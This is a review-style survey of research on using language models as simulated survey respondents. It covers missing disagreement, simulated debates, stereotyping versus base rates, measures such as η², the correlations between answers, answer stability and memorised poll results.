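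Changing the model or the settings did not restore the missing disagreement. The six models that Jang, Min and colleagues tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1, had mean gaps of 23 to 31 points. Raising GPT-6 Sol's temperature to 1 left its gap at 31 points, so always picking the most likely answer can't be the only cause. The model must also have been far too confident about what each persona would choose.

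### Simulated debates

The Korean team also had personas debate each other, which addresses the possible objection that people form many of their opinions in conversation and personas need the chance to do the same. They put personas in groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate. Depending on the question, 35% to 50% of GPT-6 Sol's personas changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. Groups that started unanimous, on either side, mostly ended close to where the balanced groups did.

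The conversation itself had little effect on where the groups ended up. For five of the six models, the final balance of opinion was nearly the same when each persona saw only its own earlier contributions. Two other models, acting as judges, still found that the personas increasingly responded to each other's points, and most personas gave reasons for both sides. A convincing transcript is therefore not evidence that the personas' opinions changed as people's would.

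The team compared the simulated debates with those of a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 simulated panellists using real survey respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among people who took a side, 57.0% of the real panel wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the material and 59.2% after a three-day session. In the simulated panels, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. After the debates, a majority in all six wanted to stop construction.

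Yet when the researchers asked without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming. Their answers when playing the panellists did not reflect this. Giving the plant a fictional name made little difference to the results.

The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, so comparing the final opinions is a little unfair. The difference in opinions before the session does not depend on it. The simulation reproduced group differences somewhat better here than in the national surveys. When two real groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the one more in favour of construction, perhaps because the records included party affiliation. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

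### When the totals do match

Some silicon samples come close to the published shares. Their makers often present this as validation, but a model can match the totals while getting the groups wrong. In the example where 70% of one group and 54% of another say yes, a model that swapped the groups would still get 62%.

In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, tested whether a match requires simulated respondents. Doudkin used questions that let people tick several options. The main results come from two American questions, about media use and recent life events, and a German one about the most important political issues. Each model played up to 500 personas, defined by four traits such as age and region. Each model also estimated, without a persona, what share of the population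 would tick each option.

Across nine combinations of model and question, the direct estimates were off by an average of 6.3 points per option, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels, and they were closer in all nine. So if a company reports that its panel came within 6 points of a published poll, a client can't conclude that the panel simulated anyone, because the same model might have come just as close by answering one question about the population.

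The panels did badly largely because there were many options that no simulated respondent chose. Counting each option once for every model that faced it, simulated respondents never ticked 66 of the 128 options. In two of five models, nobody in the American panel said they had been to an emergency room, compared with 22% of real respondents. In two of three models, none of the simulated Germans named immigration as an important issue, compared with 23% of real Germans. An average error can hide such gaps, because missing an option that 4% of people choose adds only 4 points to the error for that option.

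The persona prompt included an instruction to answer according to what was "typical and plausible", which could have suppressed unusual answers. But when Doudkin removed this instruction for one of the questions, just as many options went unchosen.

The panels did much better when each persona gave a probability for every option instead of ticking boxes. After an adjustment for the German question, which allowed at most two answers, the average error fell to 5.3 points. The probabilities were more accurate than the direct estimate in four of the nine cases, so personas don't necessarily make a population estimate worse. But the probabilities don't show how individuals behave because, as Doudkin points out, a persona that gives one option a 70% chance may still pick it every time.

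The models could also match the survey because they had memorized its published results. Doudkin therefore calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups, again for the question about life events. Using the national figures for these groups gave an average error of 7.0 points, and neither the simulated panels nor the direct estimates did better. Three groups are too few to show that the models have no information about subgroups. The questions were also largely about what people had done, and opinions might be easier to infer from someone's traits. But a company that wants to show that its panel simulates people would need to pass tests of this kind.

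### What silicon samples can still do

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) summarizes the main argument of many defenders of simulation, that language models reproduce the results of many experiments, at least in direction. This is narrower than claiming that simulation can replace surveys. A model that overstates support for two campaign messages by 20 points each could still correctly identify the more persuasive one. The failures to match survey shares don't refute this argument, but the same paper notes that models tend to overestimate the size of the effects.

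That matters for pilot studies, which researchers use to try out a design and work out how many people to interview before paying for the interviews. A simple comparison with a fixed value needs about ((1.96 + 2.33) × σ/δ)² people to have a 99% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation. A silicon sample has too little spread, which lowers σ, and exaggerates differences, which raises δ, so both errors make the calculated sample size too small.

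Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need to interview to detect whether partisan hostility had increased since 2012. The real data had a standard deviation of 31.4 and a difference of 7.8 points, which requires roughly 300 people. The simulated data had a standard deviation of 16.1 and a difference of 12.5 points, and with those values their calculation gave 33. A researcher who interviewed 33 people would have about a 30% chance of detecting the real difference.

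Simulation is safer when people check everything it produces. A survey writer can ask simulated respondents to explain how they understood a question, and fix the wording if the explanations reveal a second meaning. If the model invents a problem, the writer loses a few minutes. But the writer shouldn't use a silicon sample to decide which answer options to drop, because in Doudkin's German panels that could have meant dropping immigration.

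Forecasting is a more doubtful use. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared the two in 14 races and found a typical error in the margin between the parties of 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. With so few races, the difference could be luck. But where good polls exist, synthetic data is worth using only if it does better than they do, or nearly as well for much less money. Where there are none, a direct estimate from the same model is simpler and, in Doudkin's tests, usually at least as accurate as a panel that picks options.

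People in the polling business see similar limits. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Greenwood (2026) accepts that simulated respondents may offer some useful predictions but considers them fundamentally different from people. NORC, a research organisation that runs large surveys, also sees some promise in the method but argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality data from people.

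Jang, Min and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments. The number of distinct reasons their personas gave nearly doubled over the three rounds, even as the groups drifted towards one side. The surveys they used measure opinions, not arguments, so the team couldn't check whether Koreans would give these reasons or whether common ones are missing. Someone preparing a real debate could still start from such a list, because an argument can be worth answering regardless of how many people hold it.

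## Models asked to play members of groups: differences or stereotypes?

Real groups answer surveys differently, so a model that gives a pensioner and a student different views isn't necessarily stereotyping them. Whether it is depends on how much real pensioners and students differ.

### Telling a stereotype from a base rate

A base rate is the measured share of a group that gives a certain answer. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. A model that predicts somewhat more agreement from members of group A is using a sound base rate. If 95% of its simulated members of group A agree and 15% of those of group B do, the model matches the majority answer in both groups but exaggerates the difference between them from 20 points to 80.

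The model's difference between two groups can have the wrong sign, be too small (compression) or be too large (exaggeration). The table shows an example of each for two groups of equal size. The first row shows a rule that gives both groups the overall average.

| Answers | A agrees | B agrees | Difference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average for both | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10 points |
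| Compression | 55% | 45% | +10 | 5 points |
| Exaggeration | 95% | 15% | +80 | 30 points |
| Wrong sign | 45% | 55% | −10 | 15 points |

The exaggerating model would get a perfect score for majority agreement, yet its average error is three times what it would be if it ignored the groups. More generally, suppose a model gets the overall average right but multiplies the real difference d by a factor k. Its error for each group is |k − 1| × d/2, while the error from giving both groups the average is d/2. The model is therefore more accurate than using the average only if k is between 0 and 2, so it is still useful if it halves the difference but worse than ignoring the groups if it more than doubles it.

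### Group answers compared with the survey average

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) applied this comparison to three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys cover health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models played members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers.

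A model could fail this test even if it got the differences between groups right, because all of its answers might be off in the same direction. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and a uniform shift would not cause that.

*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same research group, measured the two problems separately. It used World Values Survey data on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in five countries, and divided respondents into up to 687 narrow groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Most of the models were small to medium-sized open models, some with extra training on German or Mexican survey answers. The study also included the commercial GPT-5.6 Terra.

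The accuracy score was 1 minus a Wasserstein distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The models' median score across 164 combinations of model version, question and answering method was 0.83. A baseline that gave every group the average distribution scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 cases.

Da Silva and colleagues then checked whether the same groups resembled each other in the models' answers as in the survey. They measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the model's answers, and correlated the two rankings of pairs. The median correlation was 0.06. Sampling noise in such narrow groups would keep even a perfect model's correlation below 1, but 0.06 is close to no relationship.

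*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the accuracy of an estimate by the number of group members a pollster would have to interview to match it. Across 20 groups and 36 questions from the U.S. General Social Survey, the overall result was as accurate as interviewing 36 members of each group. Asking OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, about the group was only as accurate as interviewing 6. On an evenly divided question, an estimate from 36 interviews has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 20 for an estimate from 6.

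The study also started from the real overall result and added the model's difference between a group and the whole public, which removes any uniform shift in the model's answers. This estimate was worth 34 interviews, no more than the overall result alone. For party groups in a set of newer polls, adding the model's differences reduced the estimate's worth from 11 interviews to 6. These results come from one small model, and the much larger Claude models in Imam's European study did improve slightly on the national figure.

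### When identity explains too much

A survey average doesn't show how individuals answered, so Chen and colleagues compared language models with predictions based on a person's traits. Besides the demographic lookup described earlier, they used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that combines the traits. On the General Social Survey, the regression correctly predicted 62% of individual answers, compared with 59% for both the lookup and the best language model.

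When the models had to give a single answer to each World Values Survey question, they matched people's answers exactly 14 to 22 percentage points less often than the lookup did. An exact match is a harsh test on the ten-point scales that many of these questions use. But the models' answers were also further from people's on average, at least 1.83 scale points away compared with 1.74 for the lookup.

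The models may have done badly because they treated identity as destiny. To test this, Chen and colleagues calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + average variance within groups)

η² is 0 if group membership doesn't help predict a person's answer and 1 if it determines the answer completely. In the example with groups A and B, η² is 0.04 for real people and 0.65 for the model. The study's stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human one, which is 0.61 here.

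In some results, the models' answers greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether governments or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, education groups differ by less than 5 points in the World Values Survey, but by 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers.

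For most models and prompts, the median index was less extreme, between 0.03 and 0.14. These figures are also less certain, because Chen and colleagues used full surveys for the human figures but only about 100 personas per question for the models, and a small sample inflates η². Even when group membership has no effect, η² averages about (g − 1)/(n − 1) for g groups and n independent answers. With seven political categories and 100 personas, each asked twice, chance would produce an η² of 0.03 to 0.06.

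The country results are weaker still. The World Values Survey part had only about 90 personas per question across 63 countries, so chance alone could make country appear to explain a third or more of the variation, even if it had no effect. Sonnet also misidentified the group with the largest share of people at the high end of a scale in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Chance could account for part of that finding too, but it could not produce a result like the one for banks.

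A model can also have a high η² without exaggerating the difference between groups. Suppose two equal groups average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. Then η² is 0.04/(0.04 + 1.44), or about 0.03. A model with the same two averages but a standard deviation of only 0.2 would have an η² of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.5. It would look like an extreme case of stereotyping even though it matches the difference between the groups exactly, because it leaves out most of the disagreement within them.

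### The persona and the person

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the two errors separately. They made a persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona stated the respondent's country, nine facts such as age and household income situation, and their answers to the survey's 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions as each persona.

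The 31 traits predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. These percentages depend partly on how much the answers vary in total, so Suchecki and Florès also expressed everything as a share of the human variance:

| Share of human variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the traits | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Left over | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
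| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The models' answers varied two to three times as much with the persona's traits as real people's answers do, and varied far too little in ways the traits don't predict. This pattern is called "over-determination". Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again doesn't restore the missing variation, since the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the traits don't predict.

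Some of the variance in people's answers that the traits don't predict comes from carelessness and momentary mood, which a simulation needn't reproduce. But even if only half of the total variance reflected stable attitudes, the traits would predict 38% of that half, far below 70%.

To check whether the larger differences between personas followed the human pattern, Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of real people with each persona's traits. The models' answers correlated with these estimates at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the answers of the real respondents, who vary around the average for people like them. So the models' answers did reflect real base rates. But by a rough calculation from the study's averages, only about half of Gemini's persona-driven variation and 40% of GPT-5-mini's follows the human pattern. The rest consists of differences between personas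 that don't appear between real people with the same traits.

The models seem to rely heavily on traits whose wording resembles the question. People's country is the best predictor of whether they think the government should reduce income differences. How much they value equal treatment accounts for only 14% of what the traits can predict, but in the models it accounts for 48% and 67%. Someone who values equal treatment may still oppose redistribution because they distrust the government or expect to pay for it, and the models seem to underestimate how common such people are. The prompt may have contributed to the models' reliance on equal treatment, because it always listed the values last, just before the question.

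In another experiment, the researchers withheld the three traits that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. The answers became more alike, with the most common option's share rising from 45% to 55% on average. A simulated population shouldn't become more uniform in this way, because describing people in less detail doesn't make them agree more. More uniform answers are sensible, though, for someone making a best guess with less information.

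### Caricatures and outsiders

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a persona talks like a member of its group. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a measure of caricature for free text. It compares what a model writes as a given persona on a given topic with two kinds of reference text, one on the same topic with no particular persona and one by the same persona on no particular topic.

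The measure has two parts. Individuation is whether a classifier can tell the persona's text from text written without a persona. Exaggeration is how far the text leans towards words typical of the persona and away from words typical of the topic. If a persona described as a Muslim woman brought up her faith in every post about gardening, the posts would score high on both. GPT-4 was particularly prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

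This measure doesn't require any text written by people, which makes it easy to use but also means it can't distinguish a stereotype from a base rate. If members of a group really mention their identity more often, an accurate simulation would score as somewhat exaggerated.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models, tested on 16 demographic identities, with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others, from outside the group, answered as they imagined a member would. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members said about themselves. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members.

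The paper suggests that both problems come from how developers train models. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so much of the text that names a group is written by outsiders. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer over its less common ones. The first explanation is plausible for groups that outsiders write about a lot. It is also a reason not to treat correct percentages as evidence of understanding, since a model could match a group's answers but give reasons its members wouldn't recognise.

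### Which groups the models get most wrong

Averages over many groups can hide large differences in accuracy. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, and on others they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. An agency that used such personas to find out who struggles to see a doctor could therefore conclude that all groups struggle equally. Some of the larger error for small minorities may be noise, because surveys have fewer respondents from these groups.

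Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, looked for similar inequality between countries. They divided World Values Survey respondents from 59 countries into 2,420 groups by country and traits such as gender, age, education and income. For each group, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options with the group's real answers, scoring similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They averaged the group scores within each country, then measured inequality as the standard deviation of the country scores divided by their mean. A model that is equally inaccurate for every country would appear perfectly equal on this measure, so Jian and colleagues also report accuracy.

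The models were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. As in the 90-society study of everyday norms, this may partly reflect how unusual a country's opinions are, not just how much text it produces.

People who break a familiar pattern are a good test of whether a model relies on a single label. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the traits of each respondent to a 2021 survey of 17,673 Americans and had them simulate answers to 30 of its policy questions. They found that the simulated answers depended heavily on party, with much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately.

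Their detailed subgroup results are for GPT-3.5, an old model. Its estimates of support for a policy were off by 10 points on average for the whole sample, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The overall error is smaller than either party's because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. All roughly 30 models in a separate comparison also had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Smith found the same weakness in Pew's digital twins.

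Shor and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Their results only partly support this. GPT-3.5 identified the majority view on 24 of the 30 questions for all Republicans but on only 15 for Black Republicans, which is no better than chance. Yet its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans, at 27 points, than for all Republicans. Black Republicans may be more evenly divided, in which case an error of the same size would more often make the model get the majority wrong. The survey included only 121 of them, too few to be sure. Among Democrats, the average error was larger for Black respondents (21 points) than for white ones (17).

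### Why some studies find compression and others exaggeration

In the studies described earlier, the estimates of everyday norms in 90 societies compressed group differences, while Smith found that Pew's digital twins exaggerated them.

Part of the disagreement is about what researchers measure. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models compress the spread of well-being but largely preserve how it varies with people's socioeconomic position. If the differences between groups stay about the same while the total spread shrinks, η² rises. Researchers could correctly describe such a model as either compressing human variation or stereotyping.

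The choice of measure can't fully explain whether models understate or exaggerate differences between groups, because the direction also changes within single studies. Da Silva and colleagues used the same personas and the same measure for all four of their questions. In 52 runs with unmodified models, the differences were too small in 43 and too large in nine. All nine exaggerations were on religious attendance or trust, and the differences in happiness and political ideology were always too small.

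Suchecki and Florès also found opposite errors on different questions. Both models' answers varied with the persona more than five times as much as people's did on whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn. But their answers varied only a half and a quarter as much as people's on interest in politics, because 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people. The error therefore depends heavily on the topic, even with the same model and prompt.

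Whether a model exaggerates or compresses group differences also depends on the trait. In GPT-5-mini's answers, personal values accounted for nearly five times as much variation as they do among people (0.35 of the human variance instead of 0.07), while country accounted for less than it does among people (0.04 instead of 0.06). A researcher using these answers would therefore find compression when comparing only countries, but exaggeration when comparing people with different values. This may be one reason why the 90-society study, which compared only societies, found compression. But not every model compresses country differences, since Gemini exaggerated the role of country (0.09) as well as that of values.

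Models differ from each other, but perhaps less than topics do. The traits predicted both models' answers best on much the same questions, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 15 questions. But Ratto found that models sometimes distort the same group in different ways on the same question. A more capable model doesn't necessarily stereotype less. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher stereotyping index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both surveys, whether the models gave single answers or probabilities.

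How researchers obtain the answers can change both the size and the direction of the error. As the earlier two-group examples showed, always giving a group's most likely answer can erase a difference between groups or make it total. Asking for probabilities avoids this. On the World Values Survey, it lowered the median index for Llama-3.3-70B from 0.14 to 0.05, but Sonnet's stayed at about 0.10. Da Silva and colleagues found that, of their measures, variation between groups depended most on the answering method, and they advise against comparing it across methods.

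These results suggest that whether models exaggerate or understate group differences depends mainly on the topic and the trait. The prompt and the model affect the size of the error and sometimes reverse its direction. A simple correction is therefore unlikely to work. Halving all simulated group differences would improve the answers about obedience but worsen those about happiness. It also wouldn't correct errors about which groups differ. Da Silva and colleagues found exaggeration in nine runs, and the correlation between the simulated and real patterns of group differences exceeded 0.1 in only one of them.

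## Tests of understanding beyond agreement

Even correct percentages for every group would not show that a model understands values, because the model could have learned those figures from published surveys. A model that understands values should also link answers to different questions as people do, give stable answers when the wording changes, and handle new questions. It should be able to identify why people hold a view and what they do about it. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, usually in separate studies with different models.

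### Links between answers

A model can correctly predict the percentage of people who say yes to each of two questions and still get the correlation between the answers wrong. Suppose half of a population says religion should play a bigger role in society, and half says mothers of young children should stay at home. If the two answers are unrelated, 25% of people say yes to both. If the same people say yes each time, 50% do. In general, the share who say yes to both is 0.25 + 0.25r, where r is the correlation between the answers, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 32.5%.

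Libovický introduced a measure of such errors, the self-correlation distance. It takes three steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, across the respondents in a country.
2. Have a model complete the whole questionnaire many times, treat each run as a respondent, and calculate the same correlations.
3. Take the difference for each pair of questions, square the differences, add them up and take the square root: √Σ(rᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)², where rᵢⱼ is the human correlation between questions i and j, and sᵢⱼ is the model's.

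A distance of 0 means that the model links all answers exactly as people do. Other values are hard to interpret alone, so Libovický also compared countries with each other. These distances ranged from 0.64 between China and Iran to 0.95 between the United States and Iran.

In one set-up, the small model Mistral 7B reasoned before each answer, with some randomness in its choice of words. Its average answers were as close to the American averages as other Western countries' averages were. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, far larger than the distance between any two surveyed populations. Its answers were too tightly linked, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people. Stereotype matching predicts this, while majority mimicry predicts weak links.

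In the same set-up, Llama 3 8B's correlations were almost as strong as the human ones, at 1.70, but its distance was still 1.29, so it must have linked the wrong questions. Its average answers were also further from the American ones than Mistral's. Across all set-ups, those with more accurate averages tended to have less accurate links.

The four models in this study are small and old, and a run is not equivalent to a human respondent. Earlier answers remained in the conversation, which may have made later answers more consistent with them. Noise also adds to the distance. With 100 runs, the correlation between two unrelated questions has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with less than 0.03 for the national surveys. But noise is unlikely to explain why Mistral's correlations were so much stronger than Llama's.

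Newer models have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three models answer US surveys as real respondents, using each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested on one of the three surveys, had the highest figures. It answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have encouraged consistency, but the two open models did not, and their answers were also too strongly correlated.

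Bang and colleagues cite a long-standing account from political science. Converse (1964) argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged tend to hold consistent sets of views. The models fail to reproduce this pattern, since almost all the people they simulate hold ideologically consistent views.

Simulations can also make the parties too similar. In Verasight's fourth test of silicon samples, the simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and the simulated Democrats were not liberal enough. Verasight had used separate statistical models to assign each simulated person a party, an ideology and a past vote, which may have produced unusual combinations such as liberal Republicans.

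*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count it as a failure when simulated answers are more neatly related to each other than people's answers are. It describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents who believed misinformation were too likely to intend to share it. The simulation also gave people's social networks less weight than they have in the human data. A campaign based on the simulation would put too much effort into correcting beliefs.

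Weaker links are not necessarily an improvement. When Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, told the models to avoid stereotypes or added life stories, the links weakened mainly because each persona answered more randomly. With these changes, one model's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent between two rounds of questions as people questioned twice, ten days apart. Random answers reproduce the disagreement between people, but not the fact that each person mostly keeps the same opinions.

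The same comparison works for groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calculates each demographic group's average answer to every World Values Survey question, then checks which averages rise and fall together across groups. Bang and colleagues report that neither personas nor extra training on survey data reproduced the human pattern, but they also cite a 2025 study by Ma and Powell in which models predicted the associations between attitudes fairly well. Models may therefore contain more information about how opinions fit together than appears in their simulated responses, just as they describe a population's disagreement better than they simulate it.

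### Value profiles

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) report much better results in *Teaching Values to Machines*. They told seven open models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten types of values, such as power or tradition. The models then completed a standard 40-item questionnaire that measures all ten. The researchers used the correlations between the ten scores to draw a map with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. They rotated and rescaled this map to fit the human one as well as possible and scored the fit from 0 to 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.87.

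A model could exaggerate all the links between values and still score well, because rescaling the map removes most of the information about how strong the links are overall. The prompts also used published descriptions of the same values that the questionnaire measures. A model that has learned from psychology texts that power conflicts with concern for everyone's welfare could produce the right map even if it has learned little about people.

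Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether values were linked to behaviour, such as donating to charity and helping others, in the models' responses as they are in human studies. The models' links correlated with the human ones at 0.59 on average. The correlation fell to about 0.42 when the researchers replaced the description of the value with a completed questionnaire, from which the models had to work out the person's values. The questionnaire version is a better test of understanding, since people rarely announce their dominant value.

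The simulated populations were most realistic when they included people without a dominant value, who make up as much as 53% of the population in human studies. Yehudai and colleagues represented this group with the answers the model gave without a value prompt. Adding the group raised the average fit of the value maps to 0.83, from 0.79 for a population divided equally among the ten values. The improvement relied on the researchers supplying the share of each kind of person, which the models had not produced on their own.

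### Stability

A model that understands a question should not change its answer when the options are reordered. Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time, whatever answer that option contains. If A is "yes" and 70% of people say yes, the model appears to match the public perfectly. If the researcher then swaps the two options, only 30% of the model's answers are "yes".

Early studies found that models' survey answers often changed with how the questions were asked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) showed that the answers were sensitive to survey design, and Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed that they depended on how the prompt was written, including whether it forced a choice between fixed options. Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) reworded World Values Survey questions and answer options and found significant effects, some of which resembled known human biases.

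People are sensitive to question wording, so perhaps a simulated respondent should be too. But a model's technical settings have no human counterpart, and they can matter just as much. With the same prompt, Mistral 7B's squared error against the American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188 when it had to choose the most likely word at every step. The model went from being as close to Americans as other Westerners are to being further from them than Iranians are.

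Newer models seem more stable, at least on some tasks. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on the same 40-item values questionnaire and on practical dilemmas. Across five versions of the instructions for each task, the standard deviation averaged 9.3% of a value's score on the questionnaire but only 2.5% on the dilemmas. Giving the questionnaire in Chinese made little difference, as each model's English and Chinese value scores correlated at 0.95 or higher.

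A model whose choices were perfectly stable would not be humanlike either. Huang and colleagues showed their human participants five of the dilemmas twice, with the four options in a different order the second time. People made the same choice 69% of the time. Some of the changes were probably due to inattention, and others to dilemmas where two options seemed equally good.

Stability also can't distinguish understanding from mimicry. A lookup table with the most common answer to each question would be perfectly stable.

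### New questions and memorised results

Survey organisations publish their results, and journalists and researchers repeat them. If a model's training text contains many reports that 62% of a country agrees with a statement, the model can learn to produce "62%" the same way it learns the capital of France. It would then get a near-perfect score in an estimation task without having learned why people agree. That is fine for someone looking up known results, but the score is weak evidence of how well the model would estimate answers to questions no survey has asked.

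Asking models whether they remember survey results can't establish whether training data affected their estimates. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, ten times per question, with the instruction to give them only if they genuinely recalled them. The models always answered that they did not. But the instruction encouraged that answer, and training data can affect a model's estimates even if the model can't identify their source. The paper notes that the check also can't rule out that the models had seen individual respondents' answers.

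Testing models on less familiar questions is more informative. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, did this in a 2026 test. It built 1,000 simulated Americans from census records and added political attitudes that it predicted from about 15,000 real interviews. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The table shows some of the errors, averaged over the answer options.

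| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Making high-skill immigration easier | 4.1 |
| Spending on military operations in Iran | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Voting for a new third party | 10.1 |
| Federal budget choices | 11.0 |
| Having heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The contrast is even larger when measured by the distribution gap, which is about 3 points for Trump's approval (three options) and 32 points for awareness of the Venezuela strikes (five options).

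Either memorised polls or party could explain this pattern. Pollsters have published thousands of results about Trump, but Verasight also gave the model each person's party, ideology and past vote, which it reports account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and in the vote for Congress. The model's error on the Iran question was fairly small, though this is hardly a standard polling question, perhaps because opinions on it divide along party lines. Awareness of an event depends more on who follows the news than on party, and the event in this survey happened after the model's training.

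The prompt also included rough estimates of how many people would answer "don't know" to familiar and unfamiliar questions, so some of the accuracy came from Verasight's own knowledge of surveys.

The simulations were less accurate on questions outside politics. In an earlier test, Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about topics such as health care, education and technology, including some political ones. The average error was 14.5 points. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini got the majority wrong on whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, and almost none of its simulated respondents said they didn't know. Verasight published the wording of its 16 newer questions and an example of its prompt, so others can try to get more accurate results.

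Academic studies have tested models on survey questions left out of their extra training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six others. Each persona included a summary of the person's values. The best model, a version of the open model Tulu 3, correctly predicted 57.9% of individual answers, up from 49.7% before the extra training. Always giving a question's most common answer would score 52.6%. Giving each country's most common answer would score 63.2%, but that rule has an advantage because it is calculated from the test answers.

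The model therefore learned something that carried over to new questions, but less than a table of national majorities contains. The test questions were left out of the extra training, but the model may have seen published results for them earlier. Ziaei describes a 2023 study by Kim and Lee, based on the General Social Survey, in which a trained model filled in opinions well for years when a question was not asked, but did less well on questions the survey had never asked.

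Another test is to give a model misleading data. Powdthavee and Geiger swapped country names, which barely changed the errors. They also reversed the data on people's own willingness to pay for climate action, so that the most willing countries appeared to be the least willing. Errors then rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, so these models were using the data.

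For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most accurate of the four, the errors rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. A model that gave similar estimates for every country would also show little effect from changing either the names or the data. The name-swapping test is therefore good evidence against memorised national figures but weaker evidence of reasoning.

### Reasons and expectations

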